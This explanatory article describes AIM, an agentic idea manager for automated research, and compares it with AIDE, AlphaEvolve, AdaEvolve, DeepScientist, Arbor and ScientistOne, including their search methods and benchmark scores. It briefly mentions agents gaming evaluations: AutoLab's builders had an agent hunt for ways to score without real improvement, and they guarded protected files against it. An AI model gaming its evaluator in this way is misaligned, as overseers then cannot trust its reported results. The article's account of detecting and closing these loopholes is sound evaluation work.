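# AIM, Google's Agentic Idea Manager for automated research

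## What AIM is and the problem it addresses

Automated research is the use of AI systems to carry out research with little or no human help. These systems propose an approach, write and run code to try it, and use the result to decide what to try next. AIM, short for Agentic Idea Manager, is a system for making that last decision. It keeps a growing pool of written research ideas and has a language model group them, rank them and choose which ones other agents will turn into code. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, writing and running code, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

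Ten researchers at Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Wisconsin-Madison built AIM. In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) report that, across ten research and engineering tasks, the system scored higher on average than any system they compared it with, by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on the other. They also argue, from a mathematical analysis, that choosing among ideas helps most when a task has many plausible approaches but few good ones.

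Choi and colleagues posted the AIM paper on 29 September 2026. It includes pseudocode, the prompts for every step that a language model performs, and a link to a project page, but not the system's code. AIM belongs to a larger programme. The projects on Google Research's *Cloud AI Research* page include agents that write and validate research papers, and agents for machine-learning engineering. Several of the AIM researchers had earlier worked on ScientistOne, another automated research system. AIM uses ScientistOne's components for drafting the first ideas and for writing code, and ScientistOne is also the strongest of the systems AIM competes against.

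### A search with a budget

In Flash Attention, one of the ten tasks, the agent receives a correct but slow C program and has to make it faster while using a single processor thread. The program performs attention, the operation with which a language model weighs each piece of its input against every other piece, on a sequence of 4,096 items. The slow version writes out the full table of 4,096 by 4,096 comparisons, about 128 megabytes of numbers, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. A programmer might think of working through the table in small tiles that fit in the processor's fast cache, using instructions that handle sixteen numbers at once, or replacing the exponential function with a faster approximation.

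In AIM, each of these remedies could become an idea, which is a short written proposal with a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan. A second agent, the solver, turns the idea into runnable code, called the solution. A fixed program, the evaluator, checks that the solution gives correct output and scores it. The score goes back to the part of the system that decides what to try next, and the loop repeats.

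A language model can propose several ideas in one reply, but testing an idea takes far more work because the solver has to write the code, get it to compile, run it and usually repair it more than once. Untested ideas therefore accumulate quickly. In one AIM run on a task about choosing training data, the pool held 33 ideas by the third round, and the system had tested eight of them. Each test required fine-tuning a language model with three billion parameters.

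Choi and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a search under a budget, which they measure mainly in executions. An execution is one run of a solution through the evaluator. On tasks like Flash Attention, they allowed 300 executions and six hours. AIM divides the executions among branches, each of which is one solver working on one idea. With 25 branches, each idea gets twelve executions, and a complete run can test at most 25 ideas, however many the pool contains.

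In symbols, let x be an idea, let g be the process that turns an idea into a solution, and let v be the evaluator. The value of the idea is then

f(x) = v(g(x)),

the score of the code that comes out of it. If testing idea x costs c(x) and the whole budget is N, the task is to choose ideas x₁, …, xₙ so as to

maximise the largest of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), subject to c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ N.

Only the best result counts, so a failed test uses up budget but does no other harm. This makes risky ideas more attractive than their average scores suggest. Suppose the best score so far is 58. One idea is certain to score 60, while another has a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring 90. The risky idea has a much lower average score (18 against 60), but it raises the best score by an average of 3.2 points (a 10% chance of gaining 32), compared with 2 for the safe idea.

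This is a small case of the tension between exploration (trying what is little known) and exploitation (pursuing what has scored well so far). A system that only exploits can spend 300 executions refining the first decent approach it found, while one that only explores never develops a good approach far enough to find out how well it works.

To simplify the formula, Choi and colleagues assume that each idea leads to exactly one solution. A real solver might write good code for an idea on one attempt and poor code on another, or write something else altogether. AIM measures how far one solver got with an idea in about a dozen executions, so a low score can come from a bad idea or from a good idea implemented badly.

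### Searching over programs and searching over ideas

Choi and colleagues divide existing systems by what they search over. In solution-driven search, the system keeps a collection of scored programs. At each step, it picks one, has a language model alter it, and runs the result. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding system from Google DeepMind, works this way, and so does AIDE, which explores a tree of programs. These systems can still produce new approaches, but they do so by editing code.

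In idea-driven search, the system chooses a written idea at each step, and a solver implements it. Choi and colleagues classify ScientistOne as idea-driven, along with DeepScientist, which keeps its ideas in a list, and The AI Scientist-v2, which arranges them in a tree.

The difference shows when a test goes badly. If a tiled version of the attention program runs slowly, tiling may be the wrong approach for this processor, or the solver may have written a clumsy inner loop. A solution-driven system stores the slow program, so its record of tiling is mixed with the details of that one implementation. An idea-driven system has a separate entry for tiling, which it can compare with other entries, attach a lesson to, or return to with a different implementation. A person reading the log can also follow the search more easily.

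Choi and colleagues name three problems that arise from separating ideas from code. The system must keep a growing pool of ideas in order, choose which ones deserve a resource-intensive test, and make sure that the code carries out the idea it came from. If the code does something else, the system credits the score to the wrong idea, which can mislead its later choices. Such a mismatch matters less in a solution-driven system, which scores and keeps the program itself.

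Automated research systems differ in how they choose what to try next. Some change a program they already have. Most earlier idea-driven systems pick an idea with a fixed rule. DeepScientist, for example, uses a formula that adds a bonus for ideas about which little is known, and ScientistOne carries the best-scoring ideas forward from round to round. AIM instead uses a language model, which makes each choice afresh based on the pool of ideas and the results so far.

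Choi and colleagues describe a continuum between the two kinds of search and call AIM a hybrid, because each solver keeps editing its own code against the evaluator until its share of executions runs out. AIM behaves much like a solution-driven system within a branch, but is idea-driven when choosing which branches to open.

### What AIM borrows from Bayesian optimisation

AIM's two central parts, the Agentic Surrogate and the Agentic Acquisition, are named after terms in Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for finding the best value of a setting, such as a neural network's learning rate, when each test takes a lot of time or resources. The method fits a statistical model that is quick to run, called the surrogate, to the results so far. For each untested value, the surrogate predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition rule combines the two into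 one number. The method tests the value with the highest number, refits the surrogate and repeats the process.

One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction and tests the setting with the highest sum. If setting A has a predicted score of 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and setting B has 65 with an uncertainty of 10, the sums are 72 and 75. The method tests B, although A has the better prediction, because B could score much higher than predicted. The weight on the uncertainty sets the balance between exploration and exploitation.

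AIM keeps this division of labour but not the mathematics. A surrogate can use the fact that nearby learning rates tend to behave alike, but ideas are paragraphs of text with no obvious measure of distance between them. So a language model reads the ideas and the results and ranks the candidates by promise, and a further step decides where to explore and where to exploit. Choi and colleagues ask only for a ranking so that the model does not have to predict accurate scores. This leaves AIM without a numerical estimate of uncertainty or a formula for weighing it against expected gain. Results that hold for Bayesian optimisation therefore do not carry over, and AIM's choices have to be justified by how well they work.

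### AutoLab and its scores

The ten tasks come from AutoLab, a benchmark for agents that work for hours on a single problem. For *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 tasks by asking researchers and engineers for problems from their own work. Fifteen tasks involve making ordinary software faster, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four require fast code for graphics processors, written in Nvidia's CUDA language. Jiefeng Chen and Jinsung Yoon co-wrote both the AIM and AutoLab papers.

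Every task gives the agent written instructions, an isolated computing environment, a working but deliberately weak program (the baseline) and a script to measure progress. The agent never sees the human-written reference solution, which is better than the baseline, or the hidden inputs that the final evaluator uses. It scores zero if its output is incorrect or if it changes a protected file. While building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues had an agent look for ways to score without improving anything, and they repaired or removed the tasks where it succeeded.

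For tasks that measure running time, the score is logarithmic. With t_B for the baseline's time, t_R for the reference's time and t for the agent's time,

score = ½ × log(t_B / t) / log(t_B / t_R).

The evaluator limits the result to between 0 and 1. A program no faster than the baseline gets 0%, and one that matches the human reference gets 50%.

On Flash Attention, the baseline takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference about 100, so the reference is 7.5 times faster. If an agent cuts the time to 50 milliseconds, its program is 15 times faster than the baseline. The score is half of ln(15) / ln(7.5), or half of 2.71 / 2.01, which is 67%. Full marks require the square of the reference's speed-up, about 56 times, or a running time of about 13 milliseconds.

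Tasks that train a model use a linear scale instead, from 0% for the baseline's quality to 100% for the reference's. In the data-selection task, the agent picks training examples for a small language model. The model's accuracy at following instructions is 38% with the baseline selection and 48% with the reference, so an accuracy of 43% scores 50%. On Flash Attention, a score of 50% would mean that the agent had matched the human.

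Choi and colleagues used five of the software-speed tasks, two of the model-development tasks, three of the four CUDA tasks and none of the puzzles. The anchors below come from Xu and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the percentage points an agent gains by halving its running time, as long as it has already beaten the baseline and stays below the maximum.

| Task | What the agent must improve | Baseline | Reference | Points for halving the time |
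|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | Attention on a processor, in C | 0.75 s | 0.10 s | 17 |
| Radix Sort | Sorting 50 million numbers, in C | 4.5 s | 0.35 s | 14 |
| AES128 Ctr | Encrypting 256 megabytes, in C | 3.0 s | 0.10 s | 10 |
| Z-order Range Scan | Counting points inside rectangles, in Rust | 2.0 s | 0.02 s | 8 |
| FFT Rust | A Fourier transform of 32,768 values | 10.0 s | 0.001 s | 4 |
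| Huffman Decode | Decompressing data, in CUDA | 56 ms | 3.1 ms | 12 |
| NTT Butterfly | A number-theoretic transform, in CUDA | 110 ms | 1.28 ms | 8 |
| ICP Correspondence Step | Matching two clouds of 3D points, in CUDA | 65 ms | 0.28 ms | 6 |
| Moving MNIST World Model | Predicting video frames | 14 dB | 20 dB | – |
| Data Select IFEval | Choosing training examples | 38% | 48% | – |

Gaining a percentage point takes different amounts of work on different tasks. Doubling the speed of the attention program raises the score more than four times as much as doubling the speed of the Fourier transform, because the Fourier baseline is so slow that the reference is already ten thousand times faster. Full marks on the Fourier task would require a running time of a tenth of a microsecond, which is too short for a processor core to read the input. No method can therefore score much above 50% on that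 task, and the average over the five software tasks gives more weight to tasks where the same speedup adds more points, especially Flash Attention. The average over the other five tasks mixes logarithmic and linear scales.

Xu and colleagues also tested how far a single agent could get on Flash Attention without an idea manager. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, cut the time to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of editing and measuring in roughly 40 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model that AIM runs on, stalled between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Across all the tasks, persistence in measuring and revising predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did.

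The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues gave each agent two hours for Flash Attention, while Choi and colleagues allowed six. Choi and colleagues also re-timed the baseline and the reference for the five software tasks on their own machines, which changes both ends of the scoring scale.

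## The case for searching over programs

The argument for solution-driven search starts from the fact that evaluators measure programs. When a system changes a program at every step and scores the new version, each score is tied to the exact code that produced it, so a mismatch between idea and code cannot misdirect the search.

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, give this view a mathematical form. Let S be the set of all possible programs for a task, and let h(s) be the score of program s. The task is then to find

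s* = the program s in S with the largest h(s).

The value of an idea, v(g(x)), includes a step g in which a solver writes the code. Searching over programs removes that step. Jiang and colleagues also stress that h depends only on the program, not on how the system reached it. The system can therefore compare any two programs directly, and the language model can work on one without rereading the run's whole history.

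Choi and colleagues accept part of this argument. They credit solution-driven search with tightly linking the evaluator and solver, so each result can guide the next change to the code.

### Tree search in AIDE and AIRA

Weco AI released AIDE in April 2024 as an agent for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants train a model on supplied data and compete on accuracy. AIDE stores every script it has tried in a tree. Each node holds a script and its score, and each link connects a script to a modified version of it.

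AIDE picks each step using a fixed rule, which stays the same as the tree of scripts grows during a run. It first writes a set number of scripts from scratch. After that, if a script has crashed and still has repair attempts left, AIDE tries to fix it. Otherwise it improves the best-scoring script that works. AIDE gives the language model the chosen script and a short summary of earlier attempts, including their scores and useful error messages. For an improvement, the model must make exactly one change, such as switching to a different training algorithm. If accuracy then rises from 81% to 83%, the gain can be attributed to the switch, whereas after five changes the cause would be unclear.

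AIDE's simple design did well against general coding agents. In 2024, OpenAI tested several agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. With the GPT-4o model, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of its attempts, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands, a general coding agent, on the same model.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, asked which part of AIDE limited its performance. They separated the search policy, which picks the program to work on, from the operators, the prompts and procedures for drafting, repairing and improving it. AIDE's policy is greedy because it returns to the best program each time. Toledo and colleagues built a family of agents called AIRA, with a greedy version and two alternatives.

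One alternative uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c × √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

Q(v) is the average score at v and below it, N(v) is the number of visits to v, N(u) is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 0.25 and the parent has had ten visits. Child A averages 0.70 over seven visits, and child B averages 0.60 over two. Their values are 0.84 and 0.87, so the search moves to B, which has the lower average but fewer visits. At the end of the path, the model writes several new versions of the program. The system scores them and updates the averages and visit counts back up to the root.

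The other alternative is an evolutionary search that keeps a population of fixed size. It picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, so programs scoring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of selection, respectively. The model then improves one parent or combines parts of two, and the new programs replace the weakest ones in the population.

Neither alternative beat the greedy policy with AIDE's operators. Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. The prompt for improving a script now included only the versions already made directly from it, which encouraged the model to try something different. The prompt for repairing a script included every earlier repair, so that the model would not undo one fix with the next. The researchers also prompted the model for simple changes at first and for more advanced ones once a script had several descendants.

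On a subset of 22 competitions, with the DeepSeek-R1 model, the new operators raised the greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Also switching the search policy to Monte Carlo tree search raised it to about 47%. Most of the gain therefore came from improving how the model changed programs, rather than how the agent chose which program to change. Systems whose main contribution is a better way of choosing, including AIM, may therefore gain little from it.

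Toledo and colleagues also found a limit to judging programs by their scores. In these competitions, an agent computes a validation score on data held back from training, but the final result depends on hidden test data. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation results kept improving, while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. If the agents had picked their final program by its test score, their medal rates would have been roughly 9 to 12 percentage points higher. An idea-driven system has the same problem because it uses the same validation scores.

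### Evolutionary search in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applies the evolutionary approach to a wider range of problems, from pure mathematics to the scheduling of Google's data centres. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a complete program, marks the blocks of code that may change and writes an evaluator. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, together with other programs to serve as inspiration.
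2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model writes an edit, usually as passages to find and replace.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent and runs the resulting program through the evaluator.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

The database draws on two older methods for keeping a population varied. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features other than the score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short attention program that takes 60 milliseconds can survive alongside a long one that takes 40, because they occupy different cells. The second method divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange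 programs. If one island settles on a poor approach, the others can continue with different ones.

AlphaEvolve can test a new program on easy cases first and drop it if it fails, which saves time when a full evaluation takes hours. The prompts can change during a run, as well as the programs. A language model can suggest new instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

Ideas still appear in this process. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the model first writes a few sentences saying that an image classifier needs more capacity and stronger regularisation (a guard against memorising the training data), then edits the code to match. But the system scores and selects the program, and it doesn't store the explanation as a separate entry that it could rank against others.

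The best evidence that a series of edits can lead to something new comes from matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical program for finding multiplication methods. Over 15 changes, it altered the program's training algorithm, starting values and measure of error, among other things. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

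FunSearch, the team's earlier system, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve handles files of hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. Both need a task that a machine can grade, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes research that depends on manual experiments.

### One persistent agent

The simplest form of solution-driven search keeps a single program instead of a tree or a population. In Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the program, runs it and keeps the edit only if the score improves.

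*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared Autoresearch with five more elaborate systems on 18 machine-learning research tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each attempted every task three times, with 100 runs of the validation test per attempt. Autoresearch improved on the starting program by an average of 19.2% of the range between the worst and best possible scores. The AI Scientist-v2, a far more complex system that Choi and colleagues class as idea-driven, improved on it by 19.3%. The figures were 17.8% for AIDE, 15.1% for OpenEvolve (an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve) and 13.2% for the tree-search version of AIRA. To make the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues had removed each system's own editor and supporting parts, which may have hurt the elaborate systems more. Even so, a complicated search method did not by itself produce a better result.

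Xu and colleagues provide broader evidence from AutoLab, where they tested 17 models on all 36 tasks, with three runs each. Every model used the same plain scaffold (the prompts, memory and control code around a language model). Models that took more steps and worked longer generally scored higher, and the study found that persistence mattered more than a good first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average score of 0.68 out of 1 and a median of 57 steps per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50 and a median of 12 steps. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 and often submitted its work after a brief search, with much of its time left.

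The successful agents kept returning to the evaluation script; a long running time alone was not enough. Xu and colleagues inspected all 302 zero-scoring runs by the 11 main models and found that in some, the agent had never submitted a final program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, spent so long reasoning between actions that it took fewer than ten before time ran out in nine of its twelve runs on the CUDA tasks.

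These comparisons across models do not prove that persistence causes success, because a more capable model may both write better code and see more ideas worth trying. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing this, Xu and colleagues ran four of the models in three scaffolds on 25 tasks. The prompt in one scaffold included instructions to keep optimising and not to submit the first working version. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 in that scaffold and 0.21 in pi-mono, a lightweight scaffold. This difference of 0.43 is larger than the gap between the best and the median model in the main study.

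The better result also cost more, at $2.05 a run compared with $0.40, and the three scaffolds differed in more than their prompts. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the persistent prompt than with the standard scaffold, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.13 and 0.20. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated trials help most when a model is poor at solving the problem in one pass.

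AIM, which also runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives each solver a fixed share of executions. Some of any advantage over a single agent could therefore come from using the whole budget, regardless of how well AIM chooses among ideas.

### What happens when a search gets stuck

Critics of solution-driven search argue that a run can spend its budget on variants of one approach. Suppose an agent has tuned an attention program to run in 60 milliseconds, and a different approach could eventually reach 20. The first version of the new approach may well take 90 milliseconds, because nobody has tuned it yet. Autoresearch would discard it at once. AIDE would keep it in the tree but go back to improving the 60-millisecond program. Choi and colleagues object that a program's score depends on both the approach and how well it is implemented.

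Results from research on solution-driven systems support the criticism. Zou and colleagues found that Autoresearch ranked first of seven systems on tasks where small edits often helped, but sixth where they rarely did. Their own system, which was one of the seven, starts like Autoresearch but opens several branches when progress stops. It had the highest average improvement, 20.8%.

Defenders reply that evolutionary systems have their own ways to maintain variety, the oldest of which are grids and islands. Two systems from February 2026, AdaEvolve and EvoX, go further by changing how they search when progress slows.

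Cemri and colleagues (2026), in *AdaEvolve*, start with several islands, each with its own archive of programs. For each island, the system tracks a number G, a running average of the squared relative improvements in the island's best score, which shrinks when improvements stop. Leaving out a tiny constant, the probability that the next step on that island explores is

0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G).

The system explores by picking a parent at random and asking the model for something different, and exploits by favouring high-scoring parents and asking for refinements. With no recent progress, G is zero and the probability of exploring is 70%. An island that improves by 10% at every step has a √G of only 0.1, which lowers that probability to 65%. As printed, the formula therefore changes the system's behaviour very little except after huge jumps in the score.

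AdaEvolve also chooses which island gets the next step. It favours islands with large recent gains and adds a bonus for islands that have had few turns. It measures gains against the best score on any island, because a weak island can improve quickly and still have low scores. A rise from 1 to 1.5 is a 50% gain for that island, but it is trivial if another island has already reached 100. The islands periodically share their best programs, and the system opens a new island when all of them stall.

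If the islands remain stuck, the system makes a separate call to a language model, which reviews the task, the evaluator and the recent failures, then writes what Cemri and colleagues call solution tactics. A tactic might be to replace a greedy method with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. The system adds the tactic to the prompts for later edits and switches to another if there is no progress.

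One of the test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A run stalled at 2.541 between steps 7 and 15. The system then wrote a tactic that called for a standard numerical optimiser to adjust the circles' positions, and the next step reached 2.610. Cemri and colleagues also removed parts of AdaEvolve one at a time, with these average scores over three runs:

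| Version of AdaEvolve | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Exploration fixed at 30% | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| Islands take equal turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Two islands throughout | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Five islands throughout | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No written tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing the tactics hurt performance the most on both problems. The second row is harder to interpret, because fixing exploration at 30% also cuts exploration to less than half its usual level. The complete system's 0.718 on signal processing equals its best single run in the main results, where the average is 0.698, so the losses in that column may be slightly overstated.

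*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) changes the search strategy itself. A strategy is code that chooses a parent program, a set of other programs to show the model, and the kind of change to request (a small refinement, a structural redesign or a free choice). The system stores every program it has scored and every strategy it has used, and it records how much progress each strategy brought and in what circumstances. It checks the best score after each tenth of the budget. If the score has barely moved, a language model uses that record to write a new strategy, and the search continues with the same collection of programs.

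On the signal-processing task, for example, EvoX searched for a program that removes noise from changing data. It began by picking parents at random and stalled by step 20. It then switched to refining the best program, which did not help because that program used a simple moving average. At step 40, it began to combine programs that were strong in different respects, such as smoothness and quick response, and the score soon rose by 0.119. Later structural redesigns added 0.056, and fine adjustments after that added 0.022. The final score was 34% higher than in a run that picked parents at random throughout and never got past simple filters.

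AdaEvolve and EvoX show that a solution-driven search can escape an approach that has stopped improving. Older ways of keeping programs varied are less reliable, because programs can differ in length or complexity and still share an approach. For example, a short tiled attention program and a long one would fill two cells of a grid that sorts programs by length. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, OpenEvolve produced the most varied programs for its number of steps but stayed closest to the starting code.

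AdaEvolve's most valuable component is a step in which a language model describes a new tactic in words before any code is written. Such a tactic is close to what Choi and colleagues call an idea. But AdaEvolve generates tactics only after its other methods have stalled, and it tries them in turn without ranking them against a growing pool of alternatives.

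## The case for choosing among ideas by a fixed rule

An idea-driven system starts every test from a written idea, so it can compare approaches before paying for any code. The system in *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) spent about $5 producing and scoring each idea. Each test cost about $20 for the coding agent, plus roughly an hour on a graphics processor. In a month of work on three AI research problems, the system produced about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. At those rates, testing the other 3,900 would have added $78,000 in coding-agent costs to a project that cost about $100,000.

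Written ideas also leave a readable record, and their lessons are easier to reuse. If an attention program fails its accuracy check because it stores numbers at low precision, the lesson applies to every other idea that relies on low precision, even if the code is very different.

Once each idea has a score, a fixed rule can choose among them by arithmetic. The same scores always lead to the same choice, so a researcher can check a decision afterwards, or change one weight and see which idea would have been chosen. Applying the rule takes no further calls to a language model, whose output might vary for the same prompt. DeepScientist, The AI Scientist-v2, Arbor and ScientistOne use this approach to different degrees, and each relies on a model for some of the judgement.

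### DeepScientist and upper confidence bounds

DeepScientist keeps its ideas in a list, along with any test results. When the list grows too long for a language model to read at once, a retrieval program picks out 15 relevant entries. A model acting as reviewer gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and exploration value. Selected ideas go to a coding agent, and any that beat the best existing method go on to further experiments and a written paper.

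The selection rule is an upper confidence bound, the name for the rule in Bayesian optimisation that adds uncertainty to the predicted score. DeepScientist substitutes the reviewer's scores for both and tests the idea with the highest value of

w₁ × usefulness + w₂ × quality + κ × exploration value,

where κ sets the weight on exploration.

Weng and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Suppose idea A adjusts the tile size in an attention program that already works well, and the reviewer gives it 80, 75 and 30. Idea B replaces the exponential function with a lookup table and gets 65, 60 and 70. The sums are 185 and 195, so the system tests B. If κ, the weight on the third score, were 0.5, the sums would be 170 and 160, and the system would test A.

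The formula is standard, but its inputs are not. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation is commonly a Gaussian process. This statistical model calculates its uncertainty from the data, so uncertainty is low near settings the search has tested and high far from them. DeepScientist's exploration value is instead a language model's rating of a piece of text. As printed, the formula also compares only the newest batch of ideas, although the accompanying description suggests that it chooses among all the untested ideas in the list.

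The selection process did much better than chance. Of the 1,100 or so tested ideas, 21 led to progress, a rate of about 1.9%. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems, the success rate was effectively zero. At 1.9%, 300 tests would produce about six successes on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.3%. But the experiment compares the whole process with random choice, so it doesn't show how much the formula contributed beyond the reviewer's scores. Picking the idea with the highest usefulness score might have worked just as well.

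The evidence that sharing lessons helped is weaker. In a separate one-week experiment, several copies of DeepScientist worked in parallel and regularly pooled their findings. They made one advance over the best human method with four graphics processors and eleven with sixteen. Weng and colleagues suggest that pooling findings explains part of this gain, but they report no run without sharing.

### Two systems that search a tree

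*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system from the company Sakana AI that runs experiments as a tree search. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more detail. It writes research proposals, drops any that closely resemble published work, and takes a proposal through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Each stage builds its own tree. Each node holds a plan in words, the script that carries it out, the results, and a critique of the plots.

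The stages run in a fixed order, and each ends when set conditions are met. Within a stage, the system chooses a failed node with a fixed probability and tries to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses which working node to develop, based on each node's scores, how its training went and the quality of its plots. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the node that starts the next one.

Choi and colleagues list this method as Monte Carlo tree search, but Lu and colleagues describe a best-first search guided by a model, with no formula based on visit counts. The tree holds versions of one research proposal, which makes it closer to AIDE's tree of scripts than to a map of competing ideas. Lu and colleagues found that larger trees led to papers with better scores from an automated reviewer. They submitted three papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, after people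 had selected the most promising outputs at each stage. One paper scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

Arbor, from Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research, uses its tree to organise the ideas themselves. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that nodes near the root hold broad directions and deeper nodes hold specific hypotheses to test. For the attention program, a direction might be to reduce memory traffic, with tiling and lower precision as two hypotheses beneath it. Each tested node also stores a score, a link to the code and a short lesson.

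A coordinator agent, which lasts for the whole run, adds hypotheses to the tree and chooses which to test. It hands each one to a short-lived executor with its own copy of the best code so far. The executor may repair its code repeatedly, up to a limit, but may not switch to another hypothesis. When the executor reports back, the coordinator rewrites the lessons on every node between the tested hypothesis and the root. A warning that lower precision failed the accuracy check, for example, can then reach ideas in other parts of the tree. Arbor then tries its best new candidate on a held-out test and adopts the code only if it beats the current best.

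Arbor's coordinator chooses hypotheses without a formula. It may favour a hypothesis because related ones did well, or because even a failure would settle an open question. Arbor therefore falls between the fixed-rule systems and AIM, because a model makes the choices but works within a tree whose shape and procedures stay the same. By default, the tree is two levels deep and a run lasts 20 cycles.

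Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on six research tasks with a limit of 48 hours. Arbor had the best held-out score on all six. On one task, which was to improve a program that answers difficult questions by searching the web, Arbor raised the program's accuracy from 45.3% to 67.7%, while Claude Code reached 53.3% using the same language model. The margin was much smaller on a set of command-line tasks, where Arbor solved about three more out of 53 than Claude Code did. Arbor decides whether to adopt new code by checking it against the same held-out test that supplies the final score, which probably inflates its results somewhat.

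### ScientistOne

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest rule of the four systems, and after the first round it relies on measured scores instead of a reviewer's predictions. It is designed to carry out a whole project, from reading the literature to writing a paper. It starts with two to four papers, follows citations to a few thousand others, narrows them down and reads up to 100 in full. From these it writes a brief covering known techniques, the best published results and a plan for experiments.

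The ideator uses this brief to propose approaches, scores them for novelty and feasibility, and sends the highest-ranked ones to separate branches. In each branch, a solver submits a limited number of versions to the evaluator. The system then keeps the K branches with the best scores and fills the remaining places with new ideas derived from them. This is a form of beam search, which carries a fixed number of the best candidates forward from each round.

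In the standard setting, ScientistOne runs five rounds of five branches, with K set to 2 and four evaluations per branch in each round. If the branches score 48, 52, 57, 61 and 66, it keeps the two that scored 61 and 66, and the ideator derives three new ideas from them. The user knows before the search starts that it will use at most 100 evaluations. At the end, the system selects the highest-scoring solution that a check has not flagged for breaking the task's rules.

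Because AIM uses the same kind of ideator and the same solver, ScientistOne is the closest available comparison for AIM's way of managing ideas. It is also a strong system in its own right. Meng and colleagues tested it on five problems from research on computer systems:

- Prism: placing language models on graphics processors.
- Cloudcast: sending data between cloud regions at low cost.
- EPLB: balancing work between the parts of a large AI model.
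- LLM-SQL: arranging tables so that a language model can reuse earlier computation.
- TXN: ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner.

The table gives each system's best result from three runs. Lower is better for Cloudcast, and higher is better for the rest. AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher also automate research from idea to paper.

| System | Prism | Cloudcast | EPLB | LLM-SQL | TXN |
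|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.89 | 626.24 | 0.1265 | 0.6920 | 2,725 |
| AdaEvolve | 26.26 | 637.10 | 0.1450 | 0.7520 | 4,310 |
| EvoX | 26.26 | 623.69 | 0.1453 | 0.7300 | 4,310 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 26.26 | 627.11 | 0.1270 | 0.7320 | 4,184 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 26.25 | 690.37 | 0.1266 | 0.6757 | 3,247 |
| AI-Researcher | 26.26 | 734.28 | 0.1449 | 0.7148 | 4,311 |
| DeepScientist | 26.26 | 620.09 | 0.1284 | 0.7307 | 4,286 |
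| ScientistOne | 26.26 | 618.08 | 0.1459 | 0.7222 | 3,906 |

ScientistOne came first on Cloudcast and EPLB. Its Cloudcast program solves a simplified problem in which data can split between routes in any proportion, then uses the answer to guide a randomised search for real routes. But on TXN, ScientistOne beat only one of the other six AI systems.

Meng and colleagues observe that scores cluster tightly across systems, and that the systems differ instead in whether a reader can trust the papers they write. On Prism, all seven AI systems score within 0.01 of one another, but on TXN the best score is a third higher than the worst. The results also include five cases where a system did worse than the human experts, four of them on Cloudcast, although Meng and colleagues write that every system matched or beat the experts on every task.

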